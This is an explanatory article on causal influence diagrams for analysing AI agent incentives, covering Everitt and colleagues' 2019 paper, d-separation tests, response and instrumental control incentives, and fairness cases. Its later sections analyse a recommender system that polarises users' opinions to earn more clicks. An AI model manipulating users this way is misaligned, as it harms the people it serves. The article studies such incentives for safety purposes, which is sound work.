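# Causal influence diagrams and agent incentives: the 2019 paper by Everitt, Ortega, Barnes and Legg and the work that followed

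## How an agent's decision is drawn as a causal diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. It shows what an agent can choose, what it knows when it chooses, what counts as success, and how the surrounding parts of the world affect one another. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out what a system could gain by learning about or changing some part of the world.

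In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Tom Everitt, Pedro Ortega, Elizabeth Barnes and Shane Legg of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, examined what can be inferred about an agent's incentives from its objective and environment alone. By incentives they mean the secondary aims that an objective and an environment produce together. A program that plays the video game Pong for points has an incentive to send the ball where its opponent cannot reach it, and an incentive to learn where that is, although nobody wrote either aim into it. The approach is useful because the inside of a trained network is hard to read, but the people who train it know its objective and its inputs.

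The wording of the question changed over time. In the abstract of Everitt's Cambridge talk on 25 January 2019, *Observation and Intervention Incentives in Causal Influence Diagrams*, the question was which variables a system would like to observe. The paper followed in February, along with a post on DeepMind Safety Research, a blog on Medium. In the March version, the question was which variables the agent "is incentivized" to observe or influence; in the September abstract, it was only which ones the agent can have an incentive to observe or influence. A smaller change was to the subtitle, from "Single Action Settings" to "Single Decision Settings". The Causal Incentives Working Group, to which Everitt belongs, now lists the paper as superseded by *Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective* (2021). *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still uses the same three kinds of node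 in its diagrams.

### Building the diagram

The paper's running example is a machine learning system that recommends how many calories a user should eat, with the user's fitness as its objective. The best intake depends on how active the user is. The system cannot measure physical activity, but it receives a step count from a fitness tracker.

The diagram starts as a causal graph, in which each arrow runs from a cause to an effect and no path along the arrows leads back to its start. Changing a variable from outside can affect the variables downstream of it but not those upstream. In this example, physical activity has arrows to step count and fitness, and calorie intake has an arrow to fitness. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, so a modeller who draws none from calorie intake to physical activity assumes that diet does not change how much people move.

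Next the modeller sorts the variables. Calorie intake is a decision node, because the agent sets it. Fitness is a utility node, which means that it takes numerical values and the agent tries to make it as high as possible on average. If there are several utility nodes, the agent does this for their sum. All other variables, here physical activity and step count, are chance nodes. The modeller also draws a dotted arrow, called an information link, from step count to calorie intake to show that the agent sees the step count before it decides. No dotted arrow comes from physical activity, so the agent has to decide without seeing it.

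A policy is a rule that gives the agent's decision, or the probabilities of its decisions, for each thing it may observe. Write *a* for activity, *s* for step count, *c* for calorie intake, *f* for fitness and π for the policy. The probability of any particular combination is then

P(a) × P(s | a) × π(c | s) × P(f | a, c).

The agent controls the third factor, and the world determines the others. A policy's expected utility is the average of *f* under these probabilities, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

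Suppose half of all users are active, and the tracker shows a high step count for 80% of active users and 20% of inactive ones. Fitness is 1 if an active user gets a large intake or an inactive user gets a small one, and 0 otherwise. A policy that recommends a large intake only when the count is high scores 0.8 on average, while one that always recommends a large intake scores 0.5. If the tracker breaks and shows a high count half the time regardless of what the user does, every policy scores 0.5 on average. The step count no longer helps the agent choose, but the diagram can keep the same arrows.

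This is why Everitt and colleagues separate the graph, which has only nodes and arrows, from the model, which adds the probabilities. They identify incentives from the graph alone, so they can show only that some choice of probabilities would produce the incentive. A particular system with that graph may still lack it, and the later wording, "can have", reflects this limit.

In reply to the worry that the graph overstates incentives, the paper cites a 1995 result by Christopher Meek that if a graph allows two variables to depend on each other, almost every choice of probabilities makes them do so. Everitt et al. expect something similar to hold for incentives. This seems too optimistic for decisions with only a few options. In the earlier example of the working tracker, if 95% of users are active, a user with a low step count is still active with a probability of about 0.83, so a large intake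 remains the best recommendation for everyone. The step count is informative but doesn't improve the decision, and this remains true if the numbers change slightly.

### When one variable carries information about another

Finding incentives from the arrows alone requires knowing when one variable can carry information about another, given what the agent already knows. This can be determined using d-separation, a tool from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. One traces each path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks every stretch of three variables along it. Each stretch has one of three shapes.

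- **Chain.** A burglar sets off an alarm, and the alarm prompts the security company to call. The call is evidence of a burglar. For someone who already knows that the alarm rang, though, the call adds nothing. Knowing the middle variable closes a chain.
- **Fork.** The weather shapes both the forecast and the greenness of a lawn, an example from Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. The forecast is informative about the lawn although neither causes the other. Once the weather itself is known, the forecast has nothing to add, so knowing the middle closes a fork as well.
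- **Collider.** Burglars and small earthquakes can both set off the alarm. On an ordinary day, news of an earthquake has no bearing on burglars. After the alarm has rung, the same news makes a burglar less likely, because it explains the noise. A collider is closed until one learns the middle variable, or something downstream of it such as the security company's call.

A path is active if every stretch of it is open. Two variables are d-connected if at least one active path joins them, and d-separated otherwise. If two variables are d-separated, learning one gives no information about the other under any probability distribution that fits the graph. If they are d-connected, learning one is informative about the other under some of those distributions.

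In the fitness example, physical activity affects both step count and fitness, so the three form a fork in the diagram. The system does not observe physical activity, so the fork is open, and step count carries information about fitness even when the calorie recommendation is fixed. If the system could observe physical activity directly, the fork would close. The paper uses this reasoning, called d-separation, to test what an agent would gain by observing. Its second test, for what an agent would gain by controlling, follows arrows forward to a utility node.

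### From advising people to predicting machines

Few of these ideas were new in 2019. The decision and utility nodes come from the influence diagrams of Ronald Howard and James Matheson, and the causal reading of the arrows comes from Pearl. Older influence diagrams did not always need every arrow to be causal, since for some purposes it was enough that whatever a decision affected lay downstream of it. By making all the arrows causal, Everitt and colleagues could ask what would happen if any variable were changed, without first adding a decision node for the change.

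The larger difference is in how the diagrams are used. Decision analysts drew influence diagrams to work out what a client should pay for a piece of information, or should pay a hypothetical wizard to control something uncertain. Computer scientists looked for information links they could delete to find the best policy faster. Everitt and colleagues wanted to predict an agent's behaviour, so they had reason to care about variables the agent never sees. The agent might infer these from what it does see, or find a way to observe them that the designer had not foreseen. Using the diagrams this way also gave AI safety researchers a common notation for problems they had mostly studied with philosophical arguments or with mathematical models built for one danger at a time.

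A diagram must meet a stricter standard to predict a system's behavior than to advise a client. Good advice is still good if the client ignores it, but a prediction fails if the system does not behave as the ideal client would.

### What the drawing assumes

The method requires someone to know the causal graph and supply it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) classes the method as descriptive because it derives what the agent has an incentive to do from a given graph. Everitt and colleagues reply that people often know or can guess a system's rough structure even when they have no idea of the probabilities, and that a modeller in doubt can repeat the analysis on several candidate graphs. That is a fair answer for a reward channel that engineers built themselves, but a weaker one for something like the way a user's opinions shift.

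Perhaps no method can avoid the causal question. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, study people who adapt to an automated decision, such as engineers applying to a firm whose software rewards open-source contributions. Contributing may make people better engineers, or better engineers may contribute more. The extra contributions would improve anyone's skill only in the first case. Miller and colleagues prove that a procedure that finds a rule inducing real improvement whenever one exists could also be used to find the direction of each arrow in the causal graph, with one query per arrow. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect.

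Their theorem, however, is about the incentives a classifier creates for people, not an AI system's own incentives. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt and colleagues assert that most types of incentive cannot be inferred without a causal model, but they list extending Miller's result to other types of incentive as future work. Their assertion is plausible, but this theorem does not establish it.

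Once the arrows are settled, someone still has to decide which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) places the utilities by giving a value node to each variable that contributes value locally, with arrows into that node from the variable and its direct effects. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experiment to identify both decisions and utilities. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because the rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

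In one example, a mouse starts on the middle one of three icy squares. It chooses left or right, goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time by choosing right and 30% by choosing left. The experimenter then puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to choosing left, its policy responds to where the cheese tends to be. A further experiment separates ends from means by removing the effect of the mouse's position on whether it gets cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that position was only a means and belongs in a chance node. Getting the cheese is the utility, and the choice of direction is the decision.

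Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that every agent behaves optimally after every experiment in the procedure, so using the procedure does not remove the need to assume optimality. They also acknowledge that a node's type depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller omits the true utility variable, the procedure labels that variable's direct causes as utilities instead.

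Under this test, a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, because it will not usually adapt when its actions start to have different effects. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy had those effects been different. For many AI systems, the diagram therefore describes what training selects for.

The experiment helps answer an objection that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised privately with the authors in 2019. In an actor-critic system, the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those estimates to choose actions. The analysis wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence its reward if only the critic is drawn as an agent, which seems a reasonable way to draw it. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the actor is also an agent, so drawing only the critic as one was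 a mistake.

In a second case, the diagram itself is ambiguous. Suppose a recommender system's score is the number of clicks that a model of the user predicts. If engineers fitted that model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model, and through it the recommender's policy. If they obtained the model in some other way, the change in people's reactions might not affect either. The same diagram fits both systems, even though only the first adapts to how it influences people. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical analysis is reliable only when the rules governing the chance and utility nodes do not respond to one another or to the agent's policy. This restricts the 2019 method, and an ordinary diagram does not show whether a system meets the condition.

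Ryan Carey, who has worked with Everitt on later incentive papers, doubted that the test identifies agents in practice. In a comment on zac_kenton's (2022) forum post *Discovering Agents*, he argued that the experimenter must already know which physical facts count as a policy, for example whether a spinal reflex does. Everitt replied that repeated interactions give a natural way to draw the line, and that a reflex gets its agency from evolution, much as a thermostat gets it from its designers. In another comment, Everitt said the work was valuable mainly for clarifying concepts and much less for practical algorithms, and if so, Carey's objection matters little.

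The remaining assumptions are about the agent's reasoning. Everitt and colleagues assume the agent is perfectly rational, and admit that this is almost always unrealistic. They argue that behaviour approaches rationality as intelligence grows, so rational behaviour indicates what an agent strives towards. But a given system may still be far from that limit and miss an incentive that the diagram correctly shows. They also assume the agent reasons causally, treating its decision as affecting only what lies downstream. Some agents might instead treat their choices as evidence about the past, and Everitt and colleagues leave open a theory of incentives for those agents. They add that incentives often depend as much on what an agent believes as on what is true, and a single diagram of the actual world leaves those beliefs out.

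Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to modelling goals in this way at all. Their main target is a 2024 measure, built on these diagrams, that scores a system's goal-directedness by how well the hypothesis of an optimising agent predicts its behaviour. They argue that if the mouse were in a grid with no cheese, wandering at random would be indistinguishable from looking for cheese. Even when there is cheese, the mouse's goal is unclear, because its behaviour may fit wanting this piece or any piece, to eat now or to keep for later. They conclude that such a measure captures how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. They also object that a diagram with one agent treats all others as part of the environment, and that versions with several agents quickly require too much computation.

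The empty grid is a problem for the measure more than for the diagrams, which take the utility as given and do not try to detect it. The diagrams have more trouble with the question of which goal an agent has. If engineers wrote the objective down, the utility node can represent what they wrote, but if a modeller has to guess the goal from behaviour, several utility nodes may fit equally well, and each can bring different incentives. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that goal attributions can be useful heuristics, provided that researchers state their modelling assumptions openly and keep to suitable settings.

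## What an agent would gain by observing or controlling a variable

Everitt and colleagues define both incentives by comparing the best expected utility an agent can reach with the best it could reach if given one extra advantage. For an observation incentive, the advantage is seeing a variable before deciding, and for an intervention incentive, it is choosing how the variable behaves. Anyone who knows the probabilities can calculate both values. A modeller who has only the diagram's arrows can use the 2019 theorems to determine whether the values could differ.

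### The observation test

Call the decision D, the variables the agent sees before deciding Pa(D), and the variable of interest X. Write V\*(X → D) for the best expected utility when there is an information link from X to the decision, and V\*(X ↛ D) for the best when there is none. The agent has an observation incentive for X if

V\*(X → D) > V\*(X ↛ D).

The definition covers only variables that are not downstream of the decision, because an agent cannot see the effects of a choice before making it. A graph with no probabilities specified permits an observation incentive if at least one choice of probabilities produces that incentive.

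The theorem covers graphs with one decision. Treat D and everything the agent sees, apart from X itself, as known. The graph permits the incentive exactly when some utility node downstream of D is then d-connected to X:

X ⊥̸ **U** ∩ desc(D) | {D} ∪ Pa(D) \ {X}.

Here **U** is the set of utility nodes, desc(D) is the set of nodes downstream of the decision, and the struck-out symbol means "d-connected". Informally, X must provide information about a utility the agent can affect, beyond what the agent's other observations already provide.

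To run the test by hand, a reader marks the decision and everything the agent sees, then traces paths outward from each utility downstream of the decision, ignoring the direction of the arrows. The reader follows each path as long as it stays open, treating the marked variables as known. If a marked variable closes a path, the path still counts as reaching that variable. Every variable that a path reaches passes the test, unless it is downstream of the decision.

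An observation that passes the test is requisite, meaning that an optimal decision may need it. Deleting the information links from all other observations, which are called nonrequisite, gives the reduced graph.

### The intervention test

Controlling X means replacing the rule that governs it. If X normally follows the probabilities P(x | pa), where pa stands for the values of its direct causes, the agent may substitute any other rule c(x | pa). The new rule can use only the same causes, and all other variables keep their old rules. Write V(π, c) for the expected utility of policy π under the new rule. The agent has an intervention incentive on X if

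max over π and c of V(π, c) > max over π of V(π).

A graph with one decision permits an intervention incentive on a non-decision variable X if and only if the reduced graph contains a directed path from X to a utility node. To check this, the modeller applies the observation test to everything the agent sees, cuts the nonrequisite links, and then follows the arrows forward from X. The links have to be cut first because a change in X might reach the decision through an observation the agent can ignore without losing utility, and the agent gains nothing from that effect.

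### The tests on a fitness tracker

Everitt and colleagues extend the calorie recommender with an estimate of walking distance, which the tracker computes from the step count alone. Their argument relies on the arrows in the diagram, so we can check it with made-up probabilities.

Let physical activity be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let the recommended intake be +1 (large) or −1 (small). Fitness is intake times activity, so it is 1 when the recommendation matches activity and −1 otherwise. The step count matches activity 80% of the time, and the distance estimate matches the step count 90% of the time. The system observes both readings.

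The agent's best policy is to follow the step count, which scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Without the step count, it would have to follow the distance estimate, which matches activity with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and so scores 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48.

| Change to the set-up | Best expected utility | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.6 | |
| Hide the step count | 0.48 | Activity joins step count to fitness through an open fork |
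| Hide the distance estimate | 0.6 | The step count, which the system sees, closes the path |
| Show the system the user's activity | 1 | An arrow runs from activity to fitness |
| Make the step count exact | 1 | The path from step count through intake to fitness survives the cutting |
| Make the distance estimate an exact copy | 0.6 | The estimate's only link has gone, so no path remains |
| Let the system set activity | 1 | An arrow runs from activity to fitness |

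The numbers match the graph in every row. They also depend on what else the system observes. If the step count is hidden, the distance estimate becomes requisite, and making it an exact copy of the count raises the best value from 0.48 to 0.6.

In two rows of the table, the system reaches the value 1 through control, but for different reasons. Setting activity changes fitness directly, since the system can make everyone active and recommend a large intake. Everitt and colleagues call this an incentive for direct control, and it requires a directed path from the variable to utility that avoids the decision. Making the step count exact improves fitness only if the system uses the better reading, so the incentive is for information. In this case the directed path runs through the decision, and the variable must also be informative about utility through a second, undirected path, which here is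 the fork at activity. A single variable can offer both kinds of benefit.

Control for information is also why control is defined as a new rule instead of a fixed value. In this example, holding the step count at one number would harm the system, because the distance estimate would then copy a constant and the best value would drop to 0.

### Where the two incentives part

Most variables in such diagrams face both incentives or neither. Two additions to the tracker example separate them.

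If the system knows exactly which firmware the tracker runs, it has no observation incentive for the firmware's designer. The designer affects the step count only through the firmware, so learning more about the designer would not help the system interpret the count. However, a more skilful designer would have produced a more accurate tracker, and a directed path runs from designer to firmware to step count to intake to fitness. The graph therefore permits an intervention incentive on the designer, even though a calorie recommender cannot train designers.

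Dirty gym clothes are the reverse case. Exercise dirties them, so they may reveal a workout that the tracker missed because its owner left it in the locker. If the clothes matched activity 90% of the time, with errors independent of the tracker's, observing them would raise the best value from 0.6 to 0.8. But no directed path leads from the clothes to fitness, so the system would gain nothing by dirtying them.

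### Why the tests never miss an incentive

The easier half of each theorem is soundness, which means that the agent has no incentive to observe or control a variable that fails the test, whatever the probabilities. For observations, suppose X is d-separated from every utility the agent can affect, given the decision and the other observations. Then the expected utility of each possible decision is the same for every value of X, so the same decision is best for all of them and a policy that ignores X loses nothing. Enrico Fagiuoli and Marco Zaffalon had published a result of this kind in 1998, and Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson another in 2001.

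*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the graph marks two observations as nonrequisite, the agent can do without both. This needed proof because the test judges each observation on the assumption that the agent keeps the others, so two observations might each be dispensable only because of the other. The proof relies on a property of d-separation that conditional independence in a probability distribution can lack. In the 2019 paper's version of the tracker example, the distance estimate is exactly 0.8 metres times the step count, so each reading makes the other superfluous. But the graph marks only the distance estimate as nonrequisite, so the link from the step count stays.

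The intervention test is therefore sound. If no directed path leads from X to a utility, changing X cannot change utility. If every such path uses a nonrequisite link, some optimal policy does not use that link. This holds even after the agent changes X's rule, because the altered model still fits the same graph, so the agent gains nothing from the change.

### Why every incentive they flag is possible

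Completeness is the harder half. For any graph that passes the test, someone has to produce probabilities under which the incentive is real.

An agent has an observation incentive for X only if X can change which decision is best. If X and utility are d-connected, they depend on each other under some probabilities, but that dependence may be useless to the agent. For example, X might change only the spread of utility. If utility is 0 for certain when X is +1, and 1 or −1 with equal chance when X is −1, the average is 0 either way. Or utility might be D + X, where D is the decision. The average then changes with X, but the best decision is always the largest D.

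The 2019 proof therefore builds suitable probabilities directly, with variables that take the values +1 and −1. In the smallest interesting case, X and S are independent fair coin flips. The agent sees only their product, O = X × S, and its utility is D × S, so it scores 1 if its decision D matches S and −1 otherwise. If O is +1, X and S are equally likely to be both +1 or both −1, so either decision scores 0 on average. The same holds when O is −1, so the best average score the agent can get is 0. If it can also see X, it can multiply the two observations to get X × O = X² × S = S, match S every time and score 1.

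For example, S could be a user's activity and X a firmware fault that reverses the tracker's reading half the time. Knowing whether the fault occurred gives no information about the activity on its own, but combined with the reading, which is the collider, it determines the activity. Longer paths use the same construction, with a coin flip at every fork and a product at every collider. Without X, the agent learns where along the path the signs switch but cannot distinguish a sequence of signs from the same sequence with every sign reversed. If the path has no collider, a simpler model is enough, in which the agent is rewarded for correctly guessing a coin flip that X reveals.

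The construction also covers control if X is changed to be 0 unless the agent intervenes. The product O is then always 0 and gives the agent no information, so the highest expected utility it can achieve is 0. Setting X to 1 makes O reveal S exactly, which raises that maximum to 1. If the path from X to utility does not pass through the decision, each variable on the path can copy the one before it, so that raising X raises utility.

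Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen tried to prove completeness for observations in 1999. According to *Agent Incentives*, they showed only that utility depends on the variable, not that knowing it helps. Everitt and colleagues claim the first correct proof, and add that two groups found the result independently in 2020, after the 2019 preprint had appeared. One was Lee and Bareinboim, who study which variables an agent should act on and which it should observe in *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies*. They cite the 2019 paper for using the condition with single decisions, so they knew of the condition itself.

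The other proof came from work on a different problem, imitation learning. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim study when a learner can match an expert's performance by imitation even though the expert sees more. In their example, drones film drivers from above, and the footage does not show the tail lights of the car in front. With probabilities similar to those of the coin flips above, a learner that copies the driver's visible habits scores 0.5 on average, while the driver scores 1.

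The coin-flip construction can fail when an agent makes several decisions, because the agent may not need to observe X at the first decision if it can observe X at a later one and do the matching then. van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, solve this by making the later decision's task depend on the earlier decision. They prove that the observation test is complete for chance variables if the modeller repeatedly removes nonrequisite links until none remain and the agent remembers enough of its past. A forgetful agent can use one decision as a message to the next. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, give an example in which the agent observes a coin at the first decision, observes only that decision at the second, and receives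 a reward that depends on the second decision matching the coin. The best value is 1 with the message and 0.5 without it. Carey and colleagues prove part of what a complete test for such agents would require and leave the rest open.

### Two universities with the same data

Everitt and colleagues apply the observation test to a well-known dispute about discrimination. Figures published in 1975 showed that Berkeley admitted a higher share of male applicants than of female applicants. This was because women applied to more competitive departments. Judea Pearl argued that the university had therefore not discriminated. His argument assumes that the university used department choice only to fill each department with the right number of students.

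Suppose two universities both want students who will perform well, and both see which department each applicant has chosen. One also wants to fill its departments correctly, while the other wants fewer women and uses department choice as a proxy for gender. In both, gender influences the choice of department, which influences admission. Because the path from gender to the decision is the same, anyone who judges by the path needs outside knowledge to label it fair or unfair.

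The observation test distinguishes the two universities by their objectives. At the first, gender affects the utilities only through department choice. The university already observes that choice, which blocks the path, so it has no reason to infer an applicant's gender. At the second, gender affects a utility directly because the university's hidden aim concerns gender. That path stays open, so the graph permits an observation incentive for gender. The university may then be inferring gender from department choice, which is a reason to suspect it of treating men and women differently.

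Everitt and colleagues admit that an outsider may not know a university's real objective. The people who train a machine learning system do know its objective, but even a harmless objective can give the system an incentive to learn someone's gender. Carey and colleagues describe a recruiter whose success depends on whether the candidates are eventually hired. If gender affects hiring other than through the recruiter's choice, knowing it can help the recruiter succeed, although the objective never mentions gender. The conclusion about the first university likewise assumes that no further arrow runs from gender to student performance.

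### Incentives that the graph permits and the system lacks

Everitt and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that almost any choice of probabilities will produce any incentive the graph permits. The earlier example in which 95% of users are active counts against this, and the gym clothes example shows how common such exceptions can be.

Suppose the clothes match activity 70% of the time instead of 90%. The step count is then the better guide whenever the two disagree, so the system always follows it and still scores 0.6. Seeing the clothes doesn't improve the score, even though they are informative and the graph flags them. The same is true at any accuracy from 50% up to 80%, which is three fifths of the range between a useless signal and a perfect one, so the result is not a coincidence of the numbers chosen.

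Observations are more likely to help when the system can make finer decisions. If it can recommend any intake on a continuous scale, and fitness falls with the square of the distance between intake and activity, the best recommendation is the average activity given what the system has seen. Even weak evidence shifts that average. With the step count alone, the best expected fitness is −0.64, and adding clothes as evidence that is 70% accurate raises it to about −0.57. It is also safer to expect a gain from direct control. In the original example, the system gains from setting activity whenever it would otherwise sometimes recommend the wrong intake.

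A negative result from either test is therefore stronger evidence than a positive one. If the arrows are right and the test finds no path, an agent that optimises the stated objective does not have the incentive, whatever the probabilities are. If the test finds a path, the probabilities determine whether the incentive exists and how large it is. The graph is the same whether an observation is worth 0.4 or a millionth of that.

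## What an agent responds to and what it uses as a means

Under the 2019 definition, a calorie recommender can have an intervention incentive on a tracker's designer, even though it has no way to influence the designer. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) treats cases like this as a fault in the definition. In its example, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if none of its moves can bring that about. Likewise, a pilot has an observation incentive for the altitude even if the altitude sensors will never work again. The old definitions describe what an agent would gain from an ability it may lack, so they overstate the incentives that shape its behaviour.

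Carey and colleagues therefore defined two new incentives, one for the variables an agent's decision responds to and one for the variables the agent uses to gain utility. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt and colleagues combined these with the 2019 results and renamed several terms. An observation incentive became positive value of information, an intervention incentive became positive value of control, and the reduced graph became the minimal reduction. The 2020 paper's control incentive became an instrumental control incentive.

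### What would have happened in the same case

Both new definitions compare what happened in a particular case with what would have happened if one variable had been different. The probabilities in an ordinary diagram do not always determine the result of that comparison. For example, two fitness trackers might both give readings that match the user's activity 80% of the time. In the first, a fault reverses one reading in five. The second works properly 60% of the time, sticks on a high count 20% of the time and sticks on a low count the other 20%. Changing how active users are would not distinguish the trackers, because each shows a high count for 80% of active users and 20% of inactive ones.

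If an active user with a high count had been inactive, the first tracker would certainly have shown a low count. The second would have done so with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, because it gives active users a high count in 80% of cases, including the 60% in which it works properly.

A structural causal influence model settles such questions by putting all the randomness into background variables, such as whether the tracker is stuck. Every other variable is a fixed function of its direct causes and its own background variable, except the decision, whose function is the agent's policy. To find out what would have happened, one keeps the background variables as they were, sets one variable to a new value and recomputes everything downstream.

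### Response incentives

A policy responds to a variable X if, in some case, setting X to another value would change the decision. Let ε be the values of the background variables, D(ε) the resulting decision, and D<sub>x</sub>(ε) the decision after someone sets X to x. The policy responds to X if D<sub>x</sub>(ε) ≠ D(ε) for some x and ε. The policy stays the same throughout this comparison, so the agent does not choose a new one after the change. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X.

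A graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if its reduced graph contains a directed path from X to the decision. A change in X can affect the decision only through something the agent observes, and there is always an optimal policy that ignores the nonrequisite observations. If every directed path from X to the decision passes through those observations, that policy makes the same decision whatever happens to X, so there is no response incentive. If a path remains in the reduced graph, the probabilities can be chosen so that every optimal policy must use information carried along it.

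In an example from Carey and colleagues, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online, hoping for good test results. The results depend on attendance, which depends on the lecturer's decision, the number of graduate students in the class and whether students fall ill. The lecturer knows the number of graduate students and what reviewers thought of a recent paper. There can be a response incentive on the number of graduate students, because knowing it is useful for the decision. There is none on the reviews, which are irrelevant to the decision, or on illness, which the lecturer cannot foresee even though it would be useful to know.

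The definition requires every optimal policy to respond, so a negative result means only that at least one optimal policy does not. If two decisions are equally good, another optimal policy could choose between them using an irrelevant variable.

### Instrumental control incentives

The second definition concerns the effect that a decision has on utility by way of X. Let X<sub>d</sub> be the value that X would have taken if the agent had chosen d. Then let U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> be the utility if the agent keeps its actual decision but X takes the value X<sub>d</sub>. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some set of observations *pa*, every optimal policy has an alternative decision d for which

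E[U<sub>X<sub>d</sub></sub> | pa] ≠ E[U | pa].

Everitt and colleagues suggest imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy affects utility.

A diagram permits this incentive if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. The path is necessary because the decision must be able to affect X, and X must be able to affect utility. If the path exists, each variable along it can copy the one before, so the decision determines utility through X. This test needs no reduced graph, because a path that starts at the decision cannot return to it without forming a cycle and therefore never uses an information link.

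The lecturer can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on attendance but not on illness. Illness has both of the 2019 incentives and neither of the new ones. The chess program has no instrumental control incentive on the opponent's resignation if no path leads from its moves to that resignation. If a crushing position might persuade the opponent to resign, the modeller should draw that path, and the diagram then permits the incentive.

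### Means and side effects

A recommender system chooses between a polarising post (D = 1) and a neutral one (D = 0). The user's opinion O equals D, and the recommender's utility is the number of clicks, 1 + 2O − D. The neutral post gets 1 click and the polarising post gets 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, so the recommender polarises. If the polarising post had left the user's opinion at 0, it would have got 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 clicks, fewer than the neutral post. The recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the opinion because holding it at 0 changes the utility from 2 to 0.

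Other formulas can produce the same click totals, and so the same choice of post, while giving the user's opinion a different role.

| Number of clicks | Neutral post | Polarising post | Polarising post with opinion held at 0 | Role of the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2O − D | 1 | 2 | 0 | Means |
| 1 + D | 1 | 2 | 2 | Side effect |
| 1 + 2D − O | 1 | 2 | 3 | Cost |

With the formula 1 + D, the recommender still polarises the user just as much, but holding the opinion at 0 makes no difference to clicks, so there is no instrumental control incentive. This might happen if people clicked on persuasive videos even before the videos changed their views.

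Carey's 2024 Oxford thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, covers such cases with a third concept, the impact incentive, which also appears in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, a later, retitled version of the 2020 paper. The modeller picks a baseline policy, a measure of distance and a threshold. There is an impact incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, the expected distance between X and its value under the baseline is above the threshold. If the baseline is always to show the neutral post, optimal behaviour moves the opinion by 1 in every row of the table, so any threshold below 1 gives an impact incentive. With a baseline recommender that already polarises everyone, the distance is 0 and there is no impact incentive.

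A diagram permits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and at least one utility node are both downstream of the decision. They need not lie on the same path. If X is not downstream, it is the same under every policy. If no utility is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so optimality does not force any change. (As printed in the thesis, the definition covers only variables that are not downstream of the decision. This must be a slip, because no policy could affect those variables.)

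Side effects can also follow closely from an effect the agent does use. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of a control incentive on one variable matters little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy. For example, if angry users click more, and the posts that anger them also polarise them, a recommender with an incentive only to anger users may choose the same posts as one with an incentive to polarise them.

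The third formula in the table, 1 + 2D − O, shows a weakness in the definition of an instrumental control incentive. The recommender polarises even though the resulting change of opinion loses it a click. Holding the opinion at 0 would raise utility from 2 to 3, but the definition requires only that utility differ, not that it fall. The recommender therefore counts as having an instrumental control incentive on the opinion, so "means" is too strong a word for some variables that satisfy the definition.

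Definitions of intent avoid this problem. Under one that Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed in 2018, an agent intends an effect, roughly, if it would no longer have a reason for its choice were the effect guaranteed anyway. Under the first formula, if the opinion were certain to become 1, the neutral post would get 3 clicks, more than the 2 that the recommender now gets by polarising. The recommender therefore polarises in order to change the opinion. Under the third formula, the neutral post would get 0 clicks with the opinion at 1, so changing the opinion is not the reason. Carey proves that intent nevertheless has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive, so the arrows alone cannot distinguish an effect that the agent wants from one that it tolerates.

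### Grade prediction and fairness

Response incentives also matter for fairness. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. Race influences which school a student attends, the school influences the student's education, and education influences grades. Gender affects none of these. The predictor's utility is its accuracy.

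In 2017, Matt Kusner and colleagues defined a decision as counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person's race or gender been different, with all the consequences of that difference included. The comparison starts from what the system observed about that person. A decision can be unfair in this sense whenever a directed path leads to it from the attribute, and here both race and gender have such a path. For example, a predictor could mark down women for no reason.

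Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if there is a response incentive on that attribute. In the grade example, gender is a nonrequisite observation, so the reduced graph omits its link to the prediction, and some optimal policy is counterfactually fair with respect to gender. The path from race through high school to the prediction remains, so the diagram permits a response incentive on race. A student of a different race might have gone to a different school and therefore received a different prediction.

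The 2019 observation test, by contrast, would on its own suggest that race is not a concern. Once the high school is known, race adds nothing to the predictor's accuracy, so the predictor has no observation incentive for race. The first Berkeley-style university passes the test for the same reason, but the path from gender through department choice to admission also remains in the reduced graph. If the response incentive is present, every optimal admissions policy is counterfactually unfair, even without any attempt to infer gender.

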